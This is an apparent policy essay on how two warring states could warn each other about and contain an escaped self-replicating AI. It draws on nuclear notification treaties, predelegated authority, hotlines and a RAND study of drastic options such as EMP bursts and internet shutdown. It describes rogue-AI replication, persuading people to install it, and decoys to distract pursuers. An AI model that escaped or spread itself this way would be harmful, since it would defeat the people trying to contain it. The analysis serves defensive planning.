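Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Members of a Soviet safety committee were on their way within three hours, and official investigators reached the site by that afternoon, a committee official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*. But Moscow did not tell other countries. According to Bowdoin College, the outside world learned of the accident on 28 April, after a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. (Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* dates the first Swedish readings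 to 27 April.) Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. Only after Sweden threatened to go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did the Soviet Union admit the accident, in a 14-second statement on the evening news of 28 April. The Politburo had met before the statement, according to the Spokesman-Review.

That was about 68 hours after the explosion. In that time, an AI with a doubling time of six hours would multiply about 2,500-fold if it had enough machines, while the Toronto worm would slightly more than triple. A better form would not have shortened the delay much, because the Soviet government knew about the accident and chose not to tell anyone.

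Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, but sets no deadline in hours. Each party must name a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list. A neutral intermediary could keep a similar list for the two sides it connects.

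Compliance since then has been mixed. Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident, 11 March 2011. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident. The convention sets a vague threshold, covering only releases that could be "of radiological safety significance for another State", and the amounts in Europe were too small to harm people. Russia could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report, even if it had admitted a leak.

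The International Health Regulations give a state up to 48 hours to assess an event and, if it may be an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A state must notify the WHO of even a single case of any of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Gomez and colleagues consider this rule the clearest precedent for a trigger that doesn't depend on harm.

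A new type of influenza is also on that list. American laboratories identified one in a patient in California on 15 April 2009 and in a second patient on 17 April, and the United States notified the WHO the next day. Reporting went less well at the start of COVID-19. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them on 1 January. The rules call for a first reply within 24 hours, but China did not provide information until 3 January. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but the WHO did not hear of it until late March 2014. The main problem there was that nobody had recognised the disease, which a reporting deadline cannot fix.

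These few well-known cases don't establish a compliance rate, but they suggest that a deadline works best when a government has little to hide or expects others to find out anyway. A self-replicating AI fits the second condition fairly well, since B may discover the replicas on its own servers, much as Sweden discovered the radiation. However, none of these governments was reporting to an enemy in wartime.

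### Whether an agreement survives a war

The convention has no clause about war. A party can leave only a year after giving written notice, so it can't lawfully withdraw at once when it invades another country. The United Nations' International Law Commission concluded in 2011 that armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. But a government fighting for survival may care little about its legal position, so how governments actually behave in war is better evidence than the law.

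India and Pakistan signed a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers in 1960 and kept it through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. India suspended it in April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, so even an agreement that has lasted through wars can fail in a crisis short of war. The two countries have also exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. This may be the closer parallel, because each side only has to send a short technical document on a fixed date and doesn't have to give anything up.

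Reporting to a third party can also continue during an invasion. On 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale attack, Ukraine told the IAEA that armed forces had taken over the Chernobyl site. Ukraine had strong reasons to publicise this, whereas A might be reluctant to report because it would be disclosing its own failure.

An agreement is therefore more likely to last if each step also benefits the state that takes it. B gains from searching its own servers whether or not it is at war with A. A promise to leave the other side's repair crews alone is more likely to be broken, because breaking it could bring a military advantage. A and B should write the procedure so that the warning and the search still work after such promises have been broken.

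### New kinds of incident and false alarms

No list of triggers will cover every case. The next rogue AI might persuade people to install it, or spread instructions between existing agents without moving any weights. The convention lets states report accidents outside its main definition. A and B could do the same by adding a general category for any AI activity that the sender can't stop and that may reach the other side. Line 1 of the form would then need room for a one-sentence description. The description would take longer to translate and be easier to misread, but it would be better than sending no message.

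How sensitive the triggers should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* hours of work in B and a late warning about a real escape costs *L* extra hours of cleaning up. If *p* is the probability that the escape is real, warning B immediately is worthwhile when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*)

If a false alarm takes up 500 hours of work and a late warning takes up 5,000, A should write as soon as the probability of an escape exceeds about 9%. If the AI is slow, a late warning might also take up only 500 hours, and A can wait until the probability reaches 50%.

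The formula leaves out trust. If A sent warnings at 9% probability, about ten out of eleven would be false, and B might stop reading them. The alert level reduces this problem because it asks B only to check its logs, so *F* is small. A can then keep the emergency level for confirmed replicas. Gomez and colleagues suggest classifying an incident by its worst plausible outcome at first, then revising the classification as facts come in. This would let A openly downgrade an emergency in its next message. In their test on ten real incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Because the sample was chosen to test the criteria, it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce in daily use.

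### If the enemies never sign

A and B may refuse to sign anything together. B might see no benefit if all the advanced AI companies are in A, or it might demand concessions in return for signing. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against such bargaining is for both states to perceive roughly equal risk. They propose a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, but two states already at war might not agree even to that.

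They could then make their commitments to a third party. In July 2022, Russia and Ukraine signed matching agreements with Turkey and the United Nations, rather than with each other, to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the next day, but the ships still sailed, and nearly 33 million tonnes of food left Ukraine before Russia withdrew a year later. A and B could each deposit a signed copy of the procedure with C in the same way. C would compare the two texts and tell both sides which parts match, and only those parts would apply.

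Parallel declarations need even less cooperation. Each government announces what it will do if it receives a warning in a certain form, without waiting for the other. The 1986 convention doesn't oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but all five official nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, declared that they intended to report them. A government can drop its declaration at any time. If A and B write theirs separately, they may also define a replica differently, but C could reduce that risk by publishing standard wording for both to adopt.

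Either substitute would keep most of the time savings, because they come from having the form, the trigger and the contact list ready. But neither would show that B's officials have thought about the steps and accepted them. A would not learn whether they had until the first real message.

### Hours saved in the invented case

The table compares the earlier estimates with rough guesses for a working procedure. It leaves out steps that the procedure doesn't change, such as noticing the escape and carrying the message across B's capital.

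| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to tell B | 4 hours → 1 hour | 48 hours → 12 hours | 168 hours, unchanged |
| Drafting and clearance | 30 → 10 minutes | 3 hours → 30 minutes | 16 hours → 1 hour |
| Translation and checking | 5 minutes, unchanged | 30 → 15 minutes | 6 hours → 1 hour |
| Passage to someone who can act | 10 minutes, unchanged | 2 hours → 1 hour | 48 → 24 hours |
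| **Time saved** | **3 hours 20 minutes** | **About 40 hours** | **44 hours** |
| **Hour zero to a reader in B** | **7 hours → under 4 hours** | **128 → 88 hours** | **636 → 592 hours** |

In the high case, A's leaders ignore the agreed deadline and argue for a week anyway. In the middle case, 36 of the 40 hours saved come from a faster decision to tell B, so the saving depends mostly on whether the leaders respect a trigger they accepted before the crisis. If they don't, the procedure saves only about four hours.

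At the Toronto worm's average pace, saving the 40 hours would mean about five replicas instead of ten when B reads the warning. With a doubling time of four days, there would be about two instead of two or three. With a doubling time of six hours, there would be about a hundredth as many, unless the AI had already run out of machines. Even with the 40 hours saved, more than 80 of the remaining 88 hours would pass before C received the message.

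## Deciding in advance who may act, and how

Even with an agreed procedure, someone has to ask the leaders for permission. In the middle estimate, A's leaders take 12 hours to approve the warning, and B's leaders then have to approve the first disconnections on their own side. Pre-delegated authority removes these waits because, before the emergency begins, the leaders give a named official, body or automatic system permission to act.

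### Three separate permissions

A government could let an official warn the enemy but not touch any servers, or the reverse, so it makes sense to treat the two permissions separately.

Permission to warn would let a duty officer in A send the agreed form through C as soon as engineers confirm a replica, removing most of the 12 hours that A's leaders would take to decide. The leaders may find this permission the hardest to give, because a warning can't be taken back and could help B obtain the model. They could keep the decision when the escaped AI is one of A's most advanced systems. That exception would bring back the delay in some of the most dangerous cases, but without it they might refuse to delegate anything.

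Permission to begin containment at home would let an agency order companies on its own territory to isolate infected machines, without a wait between locating a replica and disconnecting it. Both sides need this permission, but B's matters more for the relay, because a warning that reaches B in one hour achieves little if the person reading it has to wait until the next day for a minister's approval.

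The third permission would let C declare that a trigger has been met. The declaration would start the steps that each side has already allowed its own officials to take, but would not order anything in A or B. This removes A's decision and the first part of the relay. It would help most if A's leaders knew about the escape but kept arguing. C would need evidence of its own, such as a replica running on a server in C.

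C might not want the power to declare an emergency. A neutral messenger earns trust by adding nothing to the text, and a declaration would be C's own statement about the facts. If the declaration were wrong, both enemies might stop believing the messages C carries about everything else. A narrow rule would reduce this risk by letting C declare an emergency only after its engineers had found a working replica, and by requiring it to send the same fingerprint to both capitals at the same time.

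### Which steps to hand over

A containment step is a good candidate for advance permission if a state can take it alone, can undo it, and can take it without alarming the enemy.

| Step | Can one state take it alone? | Can the state undo it? | Could an enemy take it for an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search its own servers for the fingerprint | Yes | Nothing to undo | No |
| Cancel stolen logins | Yes | Yes, by issuing new ones | No |
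| Isolate infected servers at home | Yes | Yes, usually within minutes | Unlikely |
| Wipe infected servers at home | Yes | Only from backups | Unlikely |
| Switch off a whole data centre at home | Yes | Yes, but a restart may take days | Possibly, if the armed forces use it |
| Cut the country's links abroad | Mostly | Yes, at a high cost | Yes, as preparation for an attack |
| Delete replicas on the enemy's servers | Yes, but not lawfully | No | Yes |
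| Release a defensive AI that spreads by itself | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Shut down the global internet | Probably not | Partly | Yes |
| Set off a nuclear burst at high altitude | Yes, if it has the weapons | No | Yes, as a nuclear first strike |

An official could safely have permission for the first three measures. Wiping is worse than isolating because it destroys the records that show when each replica started and where it went next. Switching off a data centre is a borderline case. A duty officer might have permission to do it for a few hours, but probably not if a hospital or an air defence system depends on it. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible", which describes the measures at the top of the table much better than those at the bottom.

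The last three steps come from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, looked for global measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world and was an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and the American government. The replicas in the invented case fall far short of this description.

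A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may well have similar protection. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The damage to power grids and communications could hurt people more than the AI. Without prior communication between governments, the explosions would look exactly like a nuclear first strike, which rules them out for a duty officer in A, a country already at war.

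Shutting down the internet is less violent but also harder than it sounds. The United States could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them, but many of these operators are abroad, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once. Disabling the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses seems more feasible, because nine of their 12 operators are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the data, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, although disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

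Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove the replicas, and they couldn't use the internet to coordinate. In the invented case, the shutdown could also cut the networks C uses to reach its embassy in B.

Vermeer considers two kinds of defensive AI. One would copy itself onto machines and use up their computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't. The other would hunt for replicas and delete them. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter might be able to use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. But restrictions strong enough to keep the hunter under control might make it too weak. B would have a further problem, because a second AI from A breaking into its servers would look much like the first.

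Vermeer concludes that planning with other states before a crisis would make fast local and national responses possible, and that these could replace a drastic global one. The measures worth delegating are the local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he deliberately left out of his study.

### What the law already allows

Leaders can only delegate powers they have. The laws in force in late 2026 give governments some relevant powers, but those laws were mostly written for other emergencies.

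In the United States, the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. The power dates from the Second World War, and it is unclear whether it covers a data centre of rented servers. China's Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major security incident. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order would stop a company from offering the model, but it would not stop a replica running on a server whose owner doesn't know it is there.

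Bills can make these powers look greater than they are. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but not copies outside it. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, contains no such shutdown requirement. An emergency response planned around SB 1047 would have had no legal basis.

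Governments have less room to act on foreign machines. In August 2026 the White House issued a memo that lets vetted American companies carry out offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but not against hackers directed by a state (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) describes the operations as government-directed and reports warnings about escalation and attribution. An AI that nobody directs is neither a criminal group nor a state's hacker, so it's unclear whether the memo would cover it. Even if it did, a company from A that entered servers in B under such a permission would be taking one of the worst steps in the table.

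The fastest route at home may be a telephone call from a trusted agency to the hosting company, without a legal order. Hosting companies usually reserve the right to suspend a customer whose server attacks others, so a call could be enough. A and B could arrange this with their large hosting companies in advance and keep formal orders for companies that refuse.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

American presidents delegated a far more dangerous decision in the 1950s. In February 1955, a panel under MIT president James Killian recommended giving the military advance authority to fire nuclear weapons at incoming bombers. The panel thought there would be too little time to ask. President Eisenhower signed such an authorisation on 18 April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). He approved guidelines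 for a broader version in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of the Strategic Air Command.

Burr (2001), who edited the declassified documents, shows that Eisenhower worked hard on the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The instructions listed the kinds of major attack that counted, to exclude minor clashes. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower also wanted no more than six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

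Other documents contain safeguards that would also suit a cyber agency. A February 1957 draft, described on The President and the Bomb's page *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and targets and required an immediate report to the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required a commander to authenticate a nuclear attack on the United States and to tell bomber crews they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

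No commander ever used this authority, which is some evidence that carefully chosen officers don't abuse a narrow permission. But the Soviet attack the authority was meant for never came, so nobody knows how the commanders would have behaved with a confusing radar picture and no telephone line to Washington.

Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate could start a nuclear war on his own initiative, and Kennedy left the instructions in place. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes how Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came to share this worry two years later, fearing that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions, and President Johnson approved them.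 The analyst Bruce Blair's research indicates that some form of the arrangement lasted at least until the late 1980s. Governments evidently find it hard to withdraw such permission, which is a good reason to give it an end date from the start.

The Cuban missile crisis exposed a more practical problem. In October 1962 the rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional explosives against Soviet bombers. The air defence commander, John Gerhart, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that most Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile units had no conventional warheads. A general asked whether this was true across the country and was told that it mostly was, though 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The unit on its way to Florida did have them, but elsewhere leaders who wanted a conventional response would have had few Nike-Hercules missiles ready for it. An agency in B with permission to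 isolate single servers could end up in the same position if it had only practised shutting down a whole data centre.

### Faster approval for cyber operations

A closer comparison is NSPM-13, a memorandum President Trump signed in August 2018. Before that, cyber operations outside American networks needed the president's approval. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, Ney (2020), explains in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" for urgent operations to the secretary of defense.

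Cyber operations increased noticeably. In April 2019, a senior defence official told reporters that he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years on "less than two fingers", and that there had been many more since the previous August, according to C4ISRNET. General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, later told senators that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election, according to CBS News' *U.S. launched "more than 2 dozen" cyber operations to protect election*.

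These numbers suggest that waiting for the president had been an obstacle. They don't show how many hours the new process saved or whether the operations worked, because most of the details are secret. Congress had clarified the military's powers around the same time, and Cyber Command had gained experience, so the memorandum wasn't the only cause.

Political control suffered for a while. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reports that Congress had to wait more than 17 months to see the memorandum, although a congressman who then read it said he was more confident in its checks. The Biden administration later prepared a revision. An official quoted in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* said the White House would get details of planned operations well in advance and agencies could formally object. The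 president could evidently tighten the delegation without abolishing it.

Ney also notes that even when American lawyers conclude that an operation is not a use of force, the targeted state may disagree. This risk matters a great deal between enemies, and it is a reason to exclude foreign networks from any advance permission, however carefully A's lawyers describe the operation.

### Automatic pauses on stock exchanges

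Stock exchanges use machines to stop trading when prices fall too far or too fast, without waiting for a person to decide. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. One fund's automated program had sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. An automatic mechanism then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. Afterwards the selling pressure eased and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to enter new orders. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing fits its account. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause helped even though it didn't remove the original cause.

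American exchanges halted the whole stock market four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. But the S&P 500 still lost 7.6% and 9.5% on the first two of those days, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020).

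*Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* used detailed trading data from March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before such halts, rather than rush to sell as critics predict. China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of those days it was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rules that evening. The two limits were probably too close together, so traders knew after the first pause that they had little time left to sell.

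Unlike an exchange, which can stop every trader at once, A can stop only the replicas on its own territory. The comparison still helps in deciding how much to automate. The five-second pause had to be automatic because prices were collapsing faster than people could confer. If the number of replicas doubles every six hours, it grows by only about 6% in half an hour, so a person on duty has time to check the evidence before isolating a server. Automatic action makes more sense inside the developer's own network, where stopping an agent within seconds could prevent the first replica.

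### When acting at once is worth it

A duty officer with permission to act still needs to know how sure to be. The test for false alarms in the agreed procedure works here too, with the harm from waiting for the leaders in place of the cost of a late warning. With *p* again as the chance that the alarm is true, the officer should act at once if

*p* × (harm avoided by not waiting) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless act)

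Suppose that waiting for the leaders would allow 20 units of extra harm if the alarm is true, and that isolating some servers would do 1 unit of harm if it is false. The expected harms are equal when *p*, the probability that the alarm is true, is 1/21, so the officer should act if *p* is above about 5%. Most interventions at that level would be needless, and hosting companies may stop cooperating after ten of these.

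The 20 units depend on how fast the AI spreads. If a unit is the work of cleaning up one replica, and 10 replicas double every six hours, waiting nine and a half hours would add about 20 units. If they double every four days, the same wait would add less than one unit, so the officer should act alone only if the alarm was at least 58% likely to be true. For a slow AI, waking a minister would often be better than having the officer act alone.

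Once engineers have confirmed a replica, *p* is close to 1 and any step with little downside passes the test. The rule is most useful at the alert level, before that confirmation.

A step that might provoke the enemy needs another term. B could misread it whether the alarm was true or false, so being right about the AI doesn't protect A from escalation. Let *H* be the harm avoided, *F* the cost of a needless act, *r* the chance that B takes the step for an attack, and *E* the harm if B does. The officer should act only if

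*p* > (*F* + *r* × *E*)/(*H* + *F*)

The next table keeps *H* at 20 and *F* at 1, and sets the harm from escalation at 1,000 units, which is probably too low if the two states have nuclear weapons.

| Chance that B takes the step for an attack | How likely the alarm must be to justify it |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 5% |
| 0.1% | More than 10% |
| 0.5% | More than 29% |
| 1% | More than 52% |
| 2% or more | Not justified even if the alarm is certainly true |

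Real officials couldn't tell a chance of 0.5% from one of 2%, so nobody should rely on the table's exact figures. But it shows that even a small risk of escalation can outweigh a moderate benefit, which is why leaders should keep the power to approve such steps. If a warning through C reduced the chance of a misreading from 1% to 0.1%, A could justify cutting a link to B at a probability of 10% instead of 52%. A should therefore isolate its own infected servers first, then send the warning, and wait for B to acknowledge it before cutting anything the two countries share.

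### What could go wrong

Bundy's worry applies to cyber agencies too. A junior official could do something during a war that the leaders would have forbidden. If the permission covers only reversible steps on the country's own networks, the worst mistake is probably an expensive outage. An outage at a hospital or a radar station would still be serious, so the leaders should list such systems in advance and exclude them. They should also be told of every step immediately, as in the 1957 draft.

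Eisenhower's permission ended when a commander could reach the president. In the AI case, the leaders may be reachable but undecided, so a fixed time limit works better. A six-hour permission that lapses unless they renew it would leave the officer free to start while forcing them to review the case. When it lapses, the officer should lose permission to take new steps, but confirmed infected servers should stay offline until an engineer has cleaned them. If every isolated server automatically came back online, the replicas would too.

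A deliberate false trigger is harder to guard against. B could plant a harmless copy of a known model on servers in A, with a few suspicious network connections, to make A disconnect its own machines. The rogue AI might do something similar to distract its pursuers. The evidence from March 2020 is less reassuring here, because an enemy would want to cause a halt and those traders had no reason to. A can limit the damage by isolating only the machines where it finds a copy, and by requiring the leaders' approval once the total passes a ceiling, such as 2% of the country's data-centre capacity. B would then have to break into each server it wanted disconnected, and it could do more harm there by other means than by taking the server offline for a few hours.

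A could keep the ceiling secret, but it shouldn't count on hiding the whole arrangement. In September 1957, General Earle Partridge of the American air defence command told a magazine that he could use nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft without asking the president. Hardly anyone reacted until a newspaper repeated it a year later. A could announce that its officials may isolate infected servers and still keep the numbers secret. The announcement would also make B less likely to misread the isolation when it happens.

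The most worrying possibility is that two automatic systems react to each other. Suppose A cuts a link to contain the AI, software in B classifies the lost connection as the start of an attack and blocks A's networks, and A's software treats the block as confirmation. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe an extreme version, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate without human input if its state was cut off from cyberspace. They expect such a system to appeal to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons, but they don't claim that any state has one. If B had one, even B's own decision to disconnect from the world could set it off.

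Reversible steps don't fully solve this, because B's software may react before A reverses anything. A better safeguard is to forbid automatic steps triggered by the other government's actions. A loss of connection or a burst of blocked traffic from the other side would alert a person, and only a replica found on a country's own machines could start an automatic response. A and B could each tell C that they follow this rule. Neither could check the other's software, so the promise would help only if both governments saw that breaking it would endanger themselves.

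### Hours saved in the invented case

The earlier estimates stop when someone in B who can act has read the message. B then has to check it, get permission and disconnect the first infected machine. No comparable case shows how long these steps take between enemies. But in July 2026, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping a test on its own machines, and it didn't need a government's permission. The estimates below allow for this delay, and the times for getting permission are guesses.

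| B's steps after reading the message | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the message and searching servers | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Getting permission | 30 minutes → none | 18 → 1 hour | 60 → 12 hours |
| Disconnecting the first infected machine | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| **Total** | **1 hour → 30 minutes** | **24 → 7 hours** | **96 → 48 hours** |

In the middle case, the officer in B still takes an hour, because people with permission to act usually call someone first. In the high case, the officer hesitates for half a day.

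In the second table, A and B already have an agreed procedure and now add permission to warn in A and to begin containment in B.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides to tell B | 1 hour → 15 minutes | 12 → 1 hour | 168 → 48 hours |
| B takes its first step | 1 hour → 30 minutes | 24 → 7 hours | 96 → 48 hours |
| **Time saved** | **1 hour 15 minutes** | **28 hours** | **168 hours (7 days)** |
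| **Hour zero to the first step in B** | **Under 5 → under 3.5 hours** | **112 → 84 hours** | **688 → 520 hours** |

In the high case, A's officer has the authority to write but fears a court-martial and spends two days looking for support. The permission still saves five days of argument among the leaders, but it would save nothing at that stage if they withdrew it as soon as they heard about the escape.

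If A's leaders are as slow as B's, permission to act at home would also let A isolate servers on its own territory about 17 hours sooner in the middle case. The table leaves out C's power to declare an emergency, because that power's value depends on whether a replica lands in C and whether anyone there notices.

At the Toronto worm's average pace, there would be about five replicas instead of eight when B takes its first step in the middle case. With a doubling time of six hours, the 28 hours saved would reduce the number of replicas about 25-fold if machines hadn't run out. With a doubling time of four days, there would be about two replicas either way. People in A spend 72 of the remaining 84 hours noticing the escape and working out what it is.

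## Keeping direct lines and technical staff in place

Even with an agreed procedure, a message from A takes a little over four hours to reach someone in B who can act. About three of those hours are spent getting it to B's foreign ministry and then to the right agency. A standing link could remove much of this time, because the equipment, encryption keys and people would be in place before the AI escaped. The link could be a direct line between the two governments, or technical liaisons, who are specialists permanently assigned to exchange information with a counterpart on the other side. People who have exchanged notices about ordinary computer viruses for a year also know what the other side means by words such as "isolated" or "confirmed".

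### The line between Moscow and Washington

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and switched it on at the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text is easier to translate correctly. Each government made the paper tapes that encrypted its own messages and delivered matching tapes through its embassy in the other capital, so neither had to reveal its own ciphers. In the invented case, A and B have closed their embassies, so this system would fail when the spare tapes ran out unless C delivered new ones.

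Operators test the line every hour, with Washington sending in the even hours and Moscow in the odd ones. The original cable failed once when a bulldozer cut it near Copenhagen and again when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. If a fault can happen at any moment, an hourly test finds it after half an hour on average, and a monthly test after about 15 days.

The first serious use of the line, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, exposed a different problem. The American teleprinter was in the Pentagon, and McNamara, still secretary of defense, later recalled that the duty officer rang him because nobody had connected the teleprinter to the White House. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate.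 Kosygin replied the same day that he had passed this on to Egypt. A would need to give B a similar assurance before cutting a shared network link.

Most routine traffic between the two countries goes through another link, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed to set up in 1987. Staff in both capitals work around the clock, mainly exchanging fixed-format notices, such as missile launch notifications. The American director comes from the State Department and the deputy is a senior military officer, according to Elmgren and Koh.

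The war in Ukraine tested these centres. In March 2023 Russia stopped sending notices under New START, the nuclear arms treaty it had just suspended, but said it would continue to announce long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said an automatic warning had gone to the United States 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed it had received notice. Russia had an obvious reason to keep sending these warnings, since the United States might mistake an unannounced launch for a nuclear attack.

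A similar arrangement for computer incidents did worse. In 2013 the two presidents agreed to use the centres for messages about cyber incidents too, have their national computer emergency teams exchange technical data, and set up a direct telephone line between their security advisers. The Obama administration used the centres' link in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election. In April 2022 a Russian security official said Washington had closed the cyber channel. By then each government regarded the other as a main source of the attacks it wanted to discuss, which had never been true of accidental missile launches.

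### Lines that nobody answered

China's direct lines with the United States have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The newer Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. It didn't formally suspend the line either time, but its silence in 2022 was part of a protest in which it also cancelled several related military talks.

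Other lines have worked during fighting. The directors of military operations of India and Pakistan have a hotline that their staffs normally use every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. That left 85 minutes to pass orders to two armies. American officials had been talking to both governments, so the hotline alone didn't bring about the ceasefire. Each side accused the other of violations that evening.

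North Korea stopped answering South Korea's regular calls in April 2023. When an American soldier ran across the border that July, the UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice, could still reach the North Korean army through its own telephone at Panmunjom. North Korea has cut that line too, from 2013 to 2018, and during those years the UN Command sometimes sent an officer to the border with a megaphone.

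Most of the lines that failed would have failed even with better equipment. A leader who refuses a call sends a conspicuous political signal, but a government gains less by stopping a duty officer from acknowledging notices in a fixed format, because this routine exchange carries hardly any political meaning. The lines that lasted also protected both sides from a danger they feared more than dealing with each other. This makes it hard to say how much the design helped, because the governments with the most to fear from losing contact probably also maintain their lines most carefully. Still, A and B would be wise to connect two duty desks rather than two leaders, and to send a message over the link every day.

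### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to build a direct channel for AI incidents. At talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. The presidents approved the channel later that week.

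ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, but the White House fact sheet refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents". Neither text gives much more detail, and the fact sheet doesn't explain what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

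On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify the channel's staffing, the threshold for a report or the steps to take after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

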